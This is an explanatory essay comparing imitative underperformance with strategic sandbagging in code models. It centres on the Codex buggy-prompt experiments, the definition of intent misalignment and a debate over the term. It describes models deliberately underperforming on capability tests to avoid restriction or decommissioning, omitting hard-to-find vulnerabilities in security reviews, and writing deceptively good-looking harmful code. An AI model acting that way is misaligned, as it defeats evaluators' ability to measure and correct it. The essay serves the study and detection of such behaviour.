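# Imitative versus strategic underperformance in code models

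## What are the two explanations for code that is worse than a model can write?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, either by continuing a programmer's unfinished file or by following a written request. Some tasks are too hard for a given model, and it fails at them no matter how it is prompted. But a model also sometimes writes bad code for a task it can do well, so difficulty can't be the only explanation for bad code.

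Suppose a programmer wants a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. In Python, `range(1, n)` stops one short of n, so the function has to loop over `range(1, n + 1)`. The programmer gives the model a file with three correct functions, followed by the name and description of the new one, and the model correctly writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The programmer then replaces the three functions with versions that each end a loop one step too early (an off-by-one error) and leaves the request unchanged. This time the model writes `range(1, n)`, so for n = 5 the function returns 10 instead of 15.

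The model can evidently write the right version, since it just did. One explanation for the failure is imitation. Careless code tended to follow careless code in the model's training text, so the model continues a careless file in the same way. The other explanation is strategy, meaning that the model withholds the right function because a poor result serves some goal. The strategic explanation sounds far-fetched for a function that adds up numbers, but less so when the task belongs to a test that decides whether a company may release the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, showed roughly this kind of gap between what it could write and what it wrote. How to describe that gap has remained an open question.

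### How a code model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm runs the model over a very large body of existing text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. This is next-token prediction. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, which for a text of T tokens is

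L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A position where the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one where it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

The formula has no term for whether a statement is true or a program works. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inverse Scaling* that a model therefore reaches a low loss only if it predicts bad reasoning and misinformation as well as it predicts sound argument. Likewise, if a code file in the training data contains a bug, the model lowers its loss by predicting the bug. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) points out that the datasets behind code models often contain a substantial number of buggy snippets.

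Developers call this first stage pre-training, and its product is a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main forms of post-training, the stage that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on checks a computer can run. So a base model has been trained only to match existing text, while a post-trained model has also had feedback on its results.

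The prompt is the input that a user or program submits to the model. The context is everything the model can draw on when it predicts the next token, including the prompt, any files a tool has loaded, and whatever the model has written so far. The three faulty functions in the invented case are a flawed context, meaning buggy or insecure code that the model receives before it writes its own.

### How researchers score code

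A unit test is a short program that runs a function on a particular input and checks the result. For the adding function, one test might check that n = 5 gives 15. Chen and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes the unit tests for its problem. The older practice of comparing a program's text with a reference solution works badly because very different programs can do the same job. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because the public code in Codex's training data already contained solutions to many existing problems.

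A model usually draws each token at random in line with its probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one run and a broken one on the next. Researchers therefore take many samples per problem. If c samples out of n pass, the score for a single attempt, pass@1, is simply c/n. Chen and colleagues also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, which they estimate for each problem as

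pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, so the fraction is the chance that all k picks are failures. Suppose 50 of 200 samples pass. Then pass@1 is 25%, but pass@10 is about 95%.

Both numbers describe the same model on the same problem, so whether the model "can" solve it depends on k. Someone who saw only the 95% figure might say that it can, even though three in four of its answers are wrong. A comparison between two contexts therefore has to use the same k for both.

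Tests can also miss security flaws, because a function may return every expected result and still be vulnerable to attack. Studies of insecure code therefore need other criteria. Chen and colleagues, for instance, counted an RSA encryption key as clearly insecure if it was shorter than 2048 bits.

### The gap and what each explanation requires

The capability-output gap is the difference in quality between the best code researchers can get a model to write and the code it writes in a given situation. Measured with unit tests, the gap is the model's pass rate under the best known conditions minus its pass rate in that situation.

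Finding the "best known conditions" requires elicitation, which means bringing out an ability that a model already has. Chen and colleagues accept several kinds of evidence that a model has an ability: a better prompt brings it out, fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used brings it out, or the model succeeds at another task that requires it. Such evidence can show that a model is capable of something but can't rule out that it is capable of more. So, leaving aside measurement noise, the gap that researchers compute is a lower limit on the real one.

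Imitative underperformance is a capability-output gap that arises because the model matches the quality of the code it has been shown. It requires only a learned link between the quality of earlier code and the quality of later code. The model produces flawed code because that is the more probable continuation, so it needs no representation of how its output will be used and does not have to compare a right version with a wrong one. "Imitative" here refers only to matching the context, so the term excludes a model that reproduces a memorised bug from its training data in an otherwise clean file.

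Strategic underperformance, which researchers usually call sandbagging, occurs when a model writes worse code than it can because the worse code serves a goal it is pursuing. This requires much more of the model than imitative underperformance does.

First, the model needs access to the better answer. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), a study of how to detect deliberate failure, illustrates this with an example from clinical neuropsychology. Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss can set questions with two possible answers. A patient who remembers nothing will guess and get about half of them right. Guessing would produce a score as low as 20 out of 100 less than once in a billion tries, so a patient who scores that low probably recognises the right answers and avoids them.

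There is no such baseline for code. There are endless ways to write a function that fails, and a model can easily do so out of ignorance, so failed tests alone don't show whether it could have written a correct one. Evidence of that has to come from changing the conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team built underperforming models for another team to detect, set a standard of this kind. The builders trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Each such model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task with the password, which a model that had merely lost the ability would not do.

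Strategic underperformance also requires a model to have some idea of what its result will lead to. Bengio and colleagues use the term situational awareness for a model's ability to access and use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) models the reasoning as a decision problem. An agent with harmful aims works through a series of tasks while an evaluator adds up its performance. If the total passes a safety threshold, the evaluator judges the agent too dangerous, and it may be decommissioned or retrained. The paper derives conditions under which a rational agent would underperform. Roughly, it would do so when it expects to achieve more after getting through the evaluation than it gives up by scoring low during it, a comparison it could make only if it had some idea that scores have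 consequences.

Strategic underperformance also requires a goal that the poor result serves. A model can be said to have a goal if its outputs shift towards whatever brings about a certain outcome, and shift again when a different output would bring it about. Researchers can test for this behaviour without settling whether the model has experiences or beliefs. The word "goal" is easy to over-read, and in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn researchers against unwarranted mentalistic language and ask for proper control conditions. They also distinguish capability from propensity, since a model may be able to underperform when instructed to but show no tendency to do so otherwise.

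The password models show why the definition must include the goal. They have the ability and withhold it when the password is missing, but nothing in their training requires them to weigh consequences. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore treats them as a stand-in for strategic underperformance, which would come from reasoning about how to achieve some other end. An off-by-one error in the context could trigger worse code in much the same way as the missing password. So even when a model underperforms only under a specific condition, the trigger may be just a pattern in the text.

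Strategic underperformance, if it occurs, is unlikely to appear in an adding function. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes two settings where it would matter. One is a test of dangerous capabilities, where a model might hide what it can do to escape restrictions. The other is safety-critical work, such as a security review, where a model might leave out the vulnerabilities that are hardest to find. The reviewer of such work is often a person or a weaker model with no list of right answers to check it against.

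### Inability and robustness failure

Two other causes of bad code look much the same from outside. The most common is inability. If no prompt, fine-tuning or other elicitation gets a working program out of the model, there is no evidence that it can write better code than it does, and Chen and colleagues call such a system incompetent rather than misaligned.

A robustness failure is harder to rule out. In this case the model has the ability, but the prompt is so unlike anything in its training data that it performs worse. For example, a model might write worse code after a file that switches between two programming languages in the middle of each function, even if every line were correct. There would be no particular reason for its errors to resemble anything in the file. In imitation, by contrast, the flawed context is familiar, and the model continues it as such files usually continue.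 Chen and colleagues thought this distinction was probably the most important subtlety in interpreting their results.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of questions about popular misconceptions, draws similar distinctions among false statements. The language model GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked to multiply 1241 by 123, because it had not learned multiplication well enough to give the right answer, 152,643. When it answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis, it repeated something that people often write. A question's odd syntax can also lead to a false answer, which corresponds to a robustness failure. *WebGPT* (2021), on a question-answering model with access to a web browser, adds that the training objective would favour an imitative falsehood even with infinite data and computing power. More training of the same kind should therefore reduce errors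 of inability, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce off-by-one errors in code that follows other off-by-one errors, if such errors really are the most likely continuation. Neither classification has a separate category for a falsehood that serves a goal.

The location of the flaw also matters. In the invented case, the earlier functions are finished, and nothing stops the model from writing a correct one below them. But if the flaw is in the first half of the function that the model has to complete, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) notes that a correct continuation may be difficult or even infeasible. For example, if the loop already stops too early and the model may only add lines, it has to detect the error and compensate for it afterwards. That is harder than writing the function from scratch, so a lower score need not come from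 imitation.

### Why the cause matters

If a gap is imitative, it should close when someone cleans up the context. If the programmer repairs the three functions or leaves them out, the model should write the loop correctly again. A test with clean prompts would then give a fair picture of the model's ability, as far as this cause is concerned.

Cleaning the context may not help with a strategic gap, because the model is responding to the expected consequences of its score. Such a gap may persist exactly where someone is trying to measure it. Evaluators compute the gap against the model's best observed performance, so if the model held back in every test they could devise, the measured gap would be zero.

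## What did the Codex experiments find, and why was it called misalignment?

Chen and colleagues changed the code that came before a task to measure the gap between what Codex could do and what it produced. They were looking for problems that would persist or worsen as models became more capable, because those seemed likely to matter most in the long run. Plain inability mattered little for this purpose because a more capable model would presumably overcome it.

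Chen and colleagues based their prediction on how Codex was trained. OpenAI had taken GPT language models with up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. All of this training was next-token prediction, and none of it rewarded the model for being helpful. Chen and colleagues therefore thought Codex was better described as "trying" to continue its prompt than as "trying" to be helpful (the quotation marks are theirs). If so, it would continue confused code with more confused code and insecure code with more insecure code, even if it could write better code. They also expected it to introduce such flaws some of the time when the prompt was fairly good.

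### How the experiment worked

A HumanEval problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a docstring, which describes what the function should do, often with sample inputs and outputs. The model has to write the rest. Chen and colleagues took the first 30 problems in alphabetical order of function name and wrote one solution with a subtle bug for each. They already had a correct reference solution for every problem.

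One of these functions takes the names of two planets and returns the planets whose orbits lie between them. The buggy version uses a list ordered by distance from the Sun, and returns everything after the first planet named and before the second. For Jupiter and Neptune it correctly returns Saturn and Uranus. For Earth and Mercury it returns nothing, although Venus lies between them, because the code doesn't handle cases where the first planet named is farther from the Sun. The function runs without an error, and a hurried programmer might well accept it.

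The researchers then placed examples like this one, each a docstring with its solution, in front of a new task and let Codex continue. They compared four kinds of prompt:

- three examples with correct solutions
- three examples with buggy solutions
- three examples with buggy solutions, then a comment just before the new task with the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs"
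- no examples

They drew the examples at random from the 30 problems, excluding the one Codex was being asked to solve. They tested Codex models of different sizes on 158 of the 164 problems in the full set.

The most informative comparison is between a prompt with three correct examples and one with three buggy examples. Both contain detailed descriptions and finished functions in the same format, so they differ mainly in whether the functions work.

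Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature, T, controls how strongly the sampler favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token i a probability pᵢ, the sampler draws that token with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.2 the sampler raises each of them to the fifth power and rescales them to add up to 1, which turns a modest preference into a strong one. Suppose a function depends on a single choice between a right token and a wrong one, and the model gives the right token a probability of 60% after correct examples and 40% after buggy ones. At T = 0.2 those probabilities become about 88% and 12%.

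At a low sampling temperature, a fairly moderate shift in the model's probabilities can produce a large gap in pass rates. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the temperature, and two studies that use different temperatures may report different gaps for the same model. The gap is still real for users, because a low temperature is a sensible choice when someone wants only one answer. In a separate test on a Codex model with 679 million parameters, 0.2 was the best temperature for a single attempt.

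### What Codex did

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not fix the problem. Chen and colleagues plotted the pass rates against model size but did not state the size of the gap in the text.

The instruction's weak effect isn't very surprising, because Codex had not been trained to follow instructions. For Codex, the instruction to write correct code was one more line in the file. That line and the three buggy functions directly above it were both evidence about what kind of file this was, and the functions were probably stronger evidence. The result therefore doesn't show how a model later trained to follow instructions would respond.

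Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with three correct ones. Chen and colleagues counted this as another case of a model writing worse code than it can, but it doesn't fit the definition of imitative underperformance, because a prompt without examples contains no flawed code to match. Perhaps Codex, with little else to go on, wrote code of roughly the usual quality on GitHub, and three correct functions made better code more likely. But examples also show how long a typical solution is and how closely it should follow the docstring, which could raise the pass rate regardless of what the model has learned about good and bad files. Buggy examples give most of the same help, so the comparison between correct and buggy examples is easier to interpret.

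### What the widening gap can support

The trend with model size drew the most attention. McKenzie and colleagues included it in *Inverse Scaling*, a study of tasks on which larger language models do worse. They gathered these tasks from earlier papers and from a public contest, which received 99 submissions and had 11 winners. The Codex result came from an earlier paper, and they did not rerun the experiment.

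After buggy examples, larger Codex models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but they fell further short of their own performance after clean prompts. A programmer with a buggy file would therefore still have been better off with the largest model.

McKenzie and colleagues classified the trend as "unwanted imitation", their term for a model reproducing undesirable patterns from its training data. They argue that buggy code in the training data probably comes before more buggy code, so a model that predicts bugs after buggy code is imitating the data better. Users typically want the most correct code the model can write, which differs from the most likely continuation. This is a plausible interpretation of the published result, but it includes no new measurement of why the gap grew.

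A widening gap also needs careful interpretation because a model that solves very few problems can lose only those few. On ordinary HumanEval prompts, the smallest Codex model, with 12 million parameters, solved 2.0% of the problems on a single attempt, and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8%. Suppose, for illustration, that buggy examples made every model lose a quarter of these successes. The gap would be 0.5 percentage points for the smallest model and 7.2 for the largest, even though both lost the same proportion. If the smallest model lost half of its successes and the largest only a quarter, the gap would still grow with size, from 1.0 to 7.2 points.

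A growing difference in percentage points doesn't by itself show that larger models are more inclined to copy flaws. To test that, one would want to know what share of its successes each model loses, and how uncertain that share is. The uncertainty would be large for the smallest models, since 2% of 158 problems is only about three.

Chen and colleagues concluded from the trend that the misalignment "would likely persist and even get worse" if developers scaled up data, parameters and training time. The curves compare models with different numbers of parameters. According to the paper, these models trained on the same collection of Python files, for a total of 100 billion tokens, so the experiment did not vary data or training time separately. The claim about data and training time rests on the general idea that more training produces a better imitator.

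The evidence on parameter count is better but still narrow. It comes from one model family, one programming language, short self-contained functions, and bugs that one team wrote for 30 problems. It supports the claim that the gap grew with size within the Codex family under these conditions, and it is a good reason to run the same test on larger models. It can't establish that the trend continues beyond 12 billion parameters or holds for models trained differently.

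The other results in *Inverse Scaling* give some reason to doubt extrapolation in general. When other researchers tried the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, performance on seven of the tasks began to improve again at the largest sizes. The only winning task classed as unwanted imitation required models to infer that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false", and GPT-4 did better on it than the earlier trend suggested.

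McKenzie and colleagues thought the trend for this category was hard to predict, and they did not infer that imitation problems generally go away. A larger model might learn when to give more weight to the instructions in the prompt, but it might also reproduce the patterns of its training data more strongly, because training keeps pushing it towards them. Only measurements on newer code models can show which has happened.

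### What the paper meant by misalignment

The usual informal idea is that a model is "intent aligned" with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. Chen and colleagues saw that this was awkward to apply to Codex, because it is unclear to what extent such a model has intentions at all. They replaced the intention with conditions that an experiment could check. On their definition, a model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and it meets two further conditions:

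- **Ability:** the model is capable of outputting A instead.
- **Recognition:** the model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The ability condition excludes failures caused by incompetence. The recognition condition is needed because two people can give a model identical prompts and want different things. A teacher preparing a debugging exercise might have written three functions with deliberate mistakes and want a fourth with a mistake in it. A programmer who made the same mistakes by accident wants a fourth function that works. A model that continued both files with a buggy function would serve the teacher well and the programmer badly, but if nothing in the prompt separates the two situations, the programmer's bad result could reflect missing information. The failure is harder to excuse when the prompt asks for correct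 code, which is why the paper's argument relies heavily on the prompts with that instruction.

Chen and colleagues offered these as sufficient conditions for misalignment, so a model that fails to meet them might still be misaligned in some other way. They acknowledged in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

The paper's definition is easier to meet than it may first appear, because "capable" covers latent abilities as well as visible ones. An ability counts if it can be brought out by better prompts, a small amount of fine-tuning, or "model surgery", meaning direct changes to the inside of the model, as long as the technique doesn't add the ability. Similarly, a model counts as able to recognise what the user wants if a little fine-tuning would bring that ability out, even if the model doesn't use it while writing code.

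In the paper's indirect test of ability, success at a task Y that requires X counts as evidence that the model can do X. Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the paper, later published a call for research on measuring misalignment this way, and a commenter on it questioned this inference. An outside observer can rarely be sure that Y requires X, because the model may have found a way to do Y without producing X as a separate result.

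A model that repairs buggy programs, for example, seems to need to be able to locate bugs, but it might have learned to rewrite suspicious-looking passages without being able to point to the faulty line. The reply to the commenter accepted that the test needs some assumption about what happens inside the model. It compared the difficult cases to subconscious knowledge, which people can use without being able to report it. The main Codex result doesn't depend on this test, because the evidence that the model could write better code is that it did so after better examples.

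### How well the evidence supports each step

The argument that the pass rates show Codex was misaligned depends on five claims, some better supported than others.

| Claim | Support in the Codex paper |
|---|---|
| Codex writes worse code after buggy examples | Pass rates |
| The user would prefer working code | The instruction in the prompt |
| Codex can write better code | Pass rates after correct examples |
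| Codex still has that ability after buggy examples | An argument about the code on GitHub |
| Codex can tell when the user wants working code | An assumption |

The pass rates support a claim about how often Codex produces bugs, whereas the definition concerns what a model does in a particular case. The difference matters because Codex was unreliable even under ordinary conditions. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a sample from the 12-billion-parameter model has a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing the tests. On the second problem, about five out of six attempts fail anyway, so a failed attempt after buggy examples is no sign of misalignment. Chen and colleagues can conclude that Codex produces bugs more often after buggy examples than after correct ones, and that a user would prefer the lower rate.

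Chen and colleagues answered the objection that the result was a robustness failure by claiming that Codex can still write good code after buggy examples. If it could not, the ability condition would fail. They thought a robustness failure was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had designed the bugs to be common ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, in code that runs but often gives a wrong answer.

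This argument is reasonable, but they did not test it. They could have compared Codex's average loss on the correct and the buggy examples, because a model assigns low probabilities to text unlike its training data. They could also have used correct but strange examples to see whether strangeness alone lowers the pass rate.

The planet function gives some reason to want such a check. According to its docstring, Earth and Mercury should give Venus, but the code directly below returns nothing for that pair. Each bug may be common on GitHub on its own, but three carefully documented functions in a row with wrong code, at least one of which contradicts its own documentation, are probably less common. Still, the prompts are ordinary Python in an ordinary format, so their strangeness probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

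The recognition condition has the weakest support. Chen and colleagues assumed that someone could easily fine-tune Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. They are very likely right, because the instruction was a fixed line of text, which even a weak model could learn to detect. But passing such a test would show very little, because a model could learn to flag the line without linking it to the quality of the function it is about to write.

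A more demanding test would word the user's wishes in many ways, including some Codex had not seen during fine-tuning, and check whether it could still detect which users wanted working code. The assumption doesn't cover the prompts without an instruction, because they have no line stating what the user wants. For those prompts, the model would have to infer from the docstring, or from the general habits of programmers, that the bugs were accidental.

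Barnes's call for research suggested a related experiment, which would test whether a model detects that a line is buggy. She argued that if the probabilities a model assigns to a line's tokens are a good signal of whether the line contains a bug, then the model often "knows" about the bug. That would be useful evidence about Codex, since a model can only match the quality of earlier code if something inside it tracks that quality, but it would not show that the model knows what the user wants.

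The experiment is good evidence that Codex wrote worse code than it could have because of the code in its prompt. This was probably also misalignment in the paper's sense, though that conclusion relies on a lenient reading of "recognition".

### The argument about the word

The result reached many alignment researchers through the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah wrote in a personal capacity while working at DeepMind. Shah guessed that the gap grew with model size because larger models are better at linking earlier bugs to later ones. He liked the experiment because it seemed to capture what he would expect from a dangerously misaligned system, which would "know" how to do what people want but would not be "motivated" to do it.

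Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this credited the model with more agency than the evidence supported. He thought GPT-3 worked more like a simulator of the processes that produce text than like an agent with goals, and he saw no important difference between GPT-3 and Codex in this respect. He therefore regarded continuing buggy code with buggy code as intended behaviour, because training had shaped the model to do that. He added that the people who got the best results from GPT-3 had stopped treating it as an assistant that works out what they mean, and instead wrote their prompts as text for it to continue.

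Shah replied that he had said only that Codex wasn't motivated to help, which is also true of a system without any motives. He had not claimed that it was motivated to do something else. He also argued that words like "know" and "capable" don't imply goals, since it seems reasonable to say that Google Maps knows about traffic patterns.

Shah was also unpersuaded by the argument that Codex was doing what its training shaped it to do. Researchers had collected many examples of systems that earn a high reward without doing the job their designers intended. Those systems were also doing what their training rewarded, and Shah thought they were plainly misaligned. He cared about whether a model solved his problem, regardless of what it was trained to do.

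Shimi agreed that the reward examples were cases of misalignment, but he still thought "motivated" was a confusing word. It is true that GPT-3 isn't trying to kill anyone, but saying so suggests that "trying" is a sensible way to think about GPT-3. He also thought the Codex result was too obvious to belong with the reward examples, which are mostly surprising, because anyone who knew that Codex predicts the most probable next token could have expected it. Shah didn't see why obviousness should matter. A system that does something terrible is no less misaligned because people were certain in advance that it would.

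The person who wrote most of the paper's alignment appendix then asked Shimi whether he had the same complaint about its wording. Shimi read it and found it fine. The appendix puts words like "trying" in quotation marks and explains "capable" in terms of whether some prompt can get the model to do the task. Shimi also said that Shah had persuaded him that "misalignment" was the right word.

Shah's usage is defensible. When an assistant could have written working code but didn't, the user has a problem, and it is useful to have a word for that problem that doesn't depend on a theory of what happens inside the model. But Shimi's original worry was also fair. A reader who learns that a model knows how to help but isn't motivated to may easily imagine it has some other motive, and the experiment provides no evidence of one.

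### What the user wants overall

The commenter who had questioned the indirect test of ability also raised a difficulty, under Barnes's call for research, about what A and B stand for. If they are two specific programs, the model would have to be able to write exactly program A and to distinguish situations where the user wants exactly A from those where the user wants exactly B. This seemed too narrow to be of much use.

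Alternatively, A and B might be properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code". The Codex paper uses them this way, but users normally prefer working code only "all else being equal". They may also want code that is short, clear and elegant. Suppose a model can write either a short function that fails on one rare input or a correct function that runs to several hundred lines. A user writing a throwaway script might prefer the short one. It would then be wrong to call the model misaligned for producing the bug, even though it could have avoided the bug and knew that users like working code. To show that the model was misaligned, one would have to show that it could have done better on everything the user cares about taken together, and that it understood well enough how the user weighs those things against each other.

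Someone replied that the definition does implicitly contain such a condition, but that it probably wouldn't change many conclusions about the models of that time. They said that A would ideally stand for the answer the user considers best and B for every worse answer, but that more specific categories were easier to analyse. They also thought the recognition condition was hard to establish on single examples, because even a classifier that guesses at random will be right on some, and a researcher could pick those out.

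The objection is weak for the Codex experiment itself, as the commenter acknowledged. HumanEval functions are short, and it is hard to think of anything valuable a user would gain from the bug in the planet function. The objection is stronger for larger pieces of software, where a quick fix with a known weakness may be what someone asked for.

### One definition, two explanations

Suppose two models both write a faulty function after three faulty ones, despite being asked for correct code. One has learned that bad code tends to follow bad code, and continues the pattern. The other has worked out that it is being tested and that its developers will restrict it if it scores well, so it leaves a bug in on purpose. Both meet the definition of intent misalignment, because both can write the correct function and could detect the request after a small amount of fine-tuning.

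The definition depends on what a model outputs, what it could have output, and whether it can tell what the user wants, but not on why it produced the worse answer. That Codex met the definition is therefore no evidence for either explanation. Shah's description of a system that knows how to help but isn't motivated to is equally broad, since it fits both a model with no motives and one with hostile motives. The word "misalignment" is still used this broadly. A recent forum post, *when is misalignment just a bug*, has to distinguish strategic deception from the many misalignments that resemble ordinary software bugs.

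The design of the Codex experiment is more informative than the label "misalignment". Chen and colleagues varied the quality of the earlier code and added or removed an instruction. They did not tell Codex what would happen if it scored well or badly, or vary those consequences to see whether its answers changed. The experiment therefore showed that Codex responded to flawed context, but it could not show whether Codex had a goal.

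*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* attributes the result to the training objective and proposes several remedies. Developers could remove buggy and insecure code from the training data. They could label the data by quality and then ask the finished model for high-quality code, or fine-tune it on bug-free code, although such code is hard to obtain because most people find it difficult to write. They could also train the model on human judgements of whether its code was correct and helpful. These remedies would change what the model imitates or what its training rewards, and none is aimed at a model that is hiding its abilities.

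Chen and colleagues also warn of behavior closer to strategy. A highly capable and sufficiently misaligned model trained on user approval, they say, might write obfuscated code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. They present this as a reason to expect misalignment to become more dangerous as models improve. But a model trained on approval is rewarded for code that looks good to the user, whereas Codex was trained to predict what programmers had written. The danger may well be real, but a widening gap in a family of models that only learned to predict text is weak evidence for it.

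Shimi made a similar distinction at the end of his exchange with Shah. He tentatively suggested that Codex's behaviour looked like proxy alignment, where a system pursues a substitute goal that only partly overlaps with what people want. He thought this was not ideal but significantly better than deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well for the time being because doing so serves its own aims.

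## Why would a model that imitates its training data write worse code after flawed code?

Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that, among files whose first three functions all contain a bug, the fourth contains one 59% of the time. If we treat the whole function as a single prediction, a model that gives a bug a probability of 59% has an average loss of 0.68. If it gave a bug only 10%, to match how good programmers write, its loss would be 1.40. Training therefore pushes the model towards the bug, even if it could write the function correctly.

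### How earlier code points to an author

Bugs tend to follow bugs in a file because the same programmer often writes both. A programmer who mishandles the end of one loop will probably mishandle the next, so the earlier code is evidence about who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes the same point about speakers in general. It defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring the persona can make the speaker's text easier to predict.

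In symbols, the best possible prediction is

P(next | context) = Σ P(next | type, context) × P(type | context)

where the sum runs over types of author. The first factor is the probability that an author of this type would continue the file in a given way. The second is the probability that an author of this type wrote the file so far. It comes from Bayes' rule: multiply how common the type is by how likely that type was to produce the context, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

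The equation is true of any probabilities, so it describes what an ideal predictor would output but not how a neural network computes that output. A network that had learned only that buggy code tends to be followed by more bugs could give the same answers without representing authors at all. Some researchers make the stronger claim that models do something like this sum. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a "simulator" view in which a pre-trained model averages over possible characters, some much more probable than others. *R²A* (2026) uses almost the same equation, with one factor for selecting a persona and one for acting it out.

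### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Careful authors write 70% of the training files and put a bug in 10% of their functions. Careless authors write the other 30% and put a bug in 60% of theirs. With no context, the best prediction is a bug rate of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 25%.

Suppose a large model that recognises every bug is shown three buggy functions. A careful author writes three buggy functions in a row with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and a careless one with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Multiplying these by the share of each type of author, 0.7 and 0.3, gives 0.0007 and 0.0648, so the author is careless with probability 0.0648 / 0.0655, or about 99%. The model therefore predicts about a 59% chance that the next function has a bug. After three clean functions, the same calculation gives a 4% chance that the author is careless and a 12% chance of a bug.

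A small model can't recognise the bugs. It detects only a weak cue, perhaps a clumsy variable name, which appears in 60% of buggy functions and 40% of clean ones. The cue therefore appears in 52% of careless authors' functions and 42% of careful authors' functions, so it barely distinguishes the two groups. The small model predicts a bug 32% of the time if all of the three buggy functions contain the cue, and 20% of the time if none of the three clean functions does.

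Both models also make mistakes of their own. Suppose these break 10% of the large model's otherwise correct functions and 50% of the small model's.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted bug rate after three buggy functions | 59% | 32% |
| Predicted bug rate after three clean functions | 12% | 20% |
| Correct code after three buggy functions | 36% | 34% |
| Correct code after three clean functions | 79% | 40% |
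| Gap between the two contexts | 43 points | 6 points |

In this calculation, which gives neither model a goal, the large model writes slightly more correct code than the small one after buggy functions, but falls much further short of what it can do. The Codex family shows the same pattern.

Most of the growth in the gap comes from better bug detection. If the large model detected bugs only as well as the small model but kept its lower error rate, the gap would be 11 points, and it would lose about 16% of its successes, the same share as the small model. With perfect detection, it loses 54%. The share of successes lost is therefore more informative than the gap in points.

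The example favors the small model in one respect, because its three weak cues all point the right way, which happens only about one time in five. Averaged over every combination of cues, the small model writes correct code about 37% of the time after buggy functions and 38% after clean ones, so the large model is no longer ahead after buggy functions. Correctness after flawed code rises with model size only if the gain in ability outweighs the gain in sensitivity. The account predicts a wider gap between correctness after clean code and after flawed code much more firmly than it predicts a rise or a fall in correctness after flawed code.

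### Do models infer who is writing?

Chess is a good place to check whether models learn to infer skill, because players have numerical ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on the moves of 16 million human games. The models were trained only to predict the next character, and their training text did not include the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the larger model and 69.3% accurate on an untrained network of the same size, so learning to predict moves had evidently led the model to represent some information about player skill.

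In the more interesting test, the models played against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, sometimes after a bad start of 20 random moves. Those moves cut the larger model's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the smaller model's from 49.6% to 15.7%. This looks a lot like the Codex result. The larger model still won slightly more often after the random moves, but its win rate fell by 53 percentage points, compared with 34 for the smaller model.

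Karvonen suggested that the models continued such games as if weak players were playing them. To test this, Karvonen took the average difference between activations in high-skill and low-skill games and added it to the models' activations during play. The larger model's win rate after random moves rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, and the smaller model's from 15.7% to 31.3%. From a normal starting position, the same change raised the larger model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. I'd expect this pattern if the random moves had lowered the models' estimate of the players' skill. The recovery was only partial, and some of the remaining loss may have occurred because the positions were strange or hard to win.

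In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside Maia-2, a chess model, while it imitates a weak player. Maia-2 receives a board position and a rating and predicts the move a human with that rating would make. They selected more than a million positions where it blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. When they retrained only the model's final layer, best-move accuracy in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

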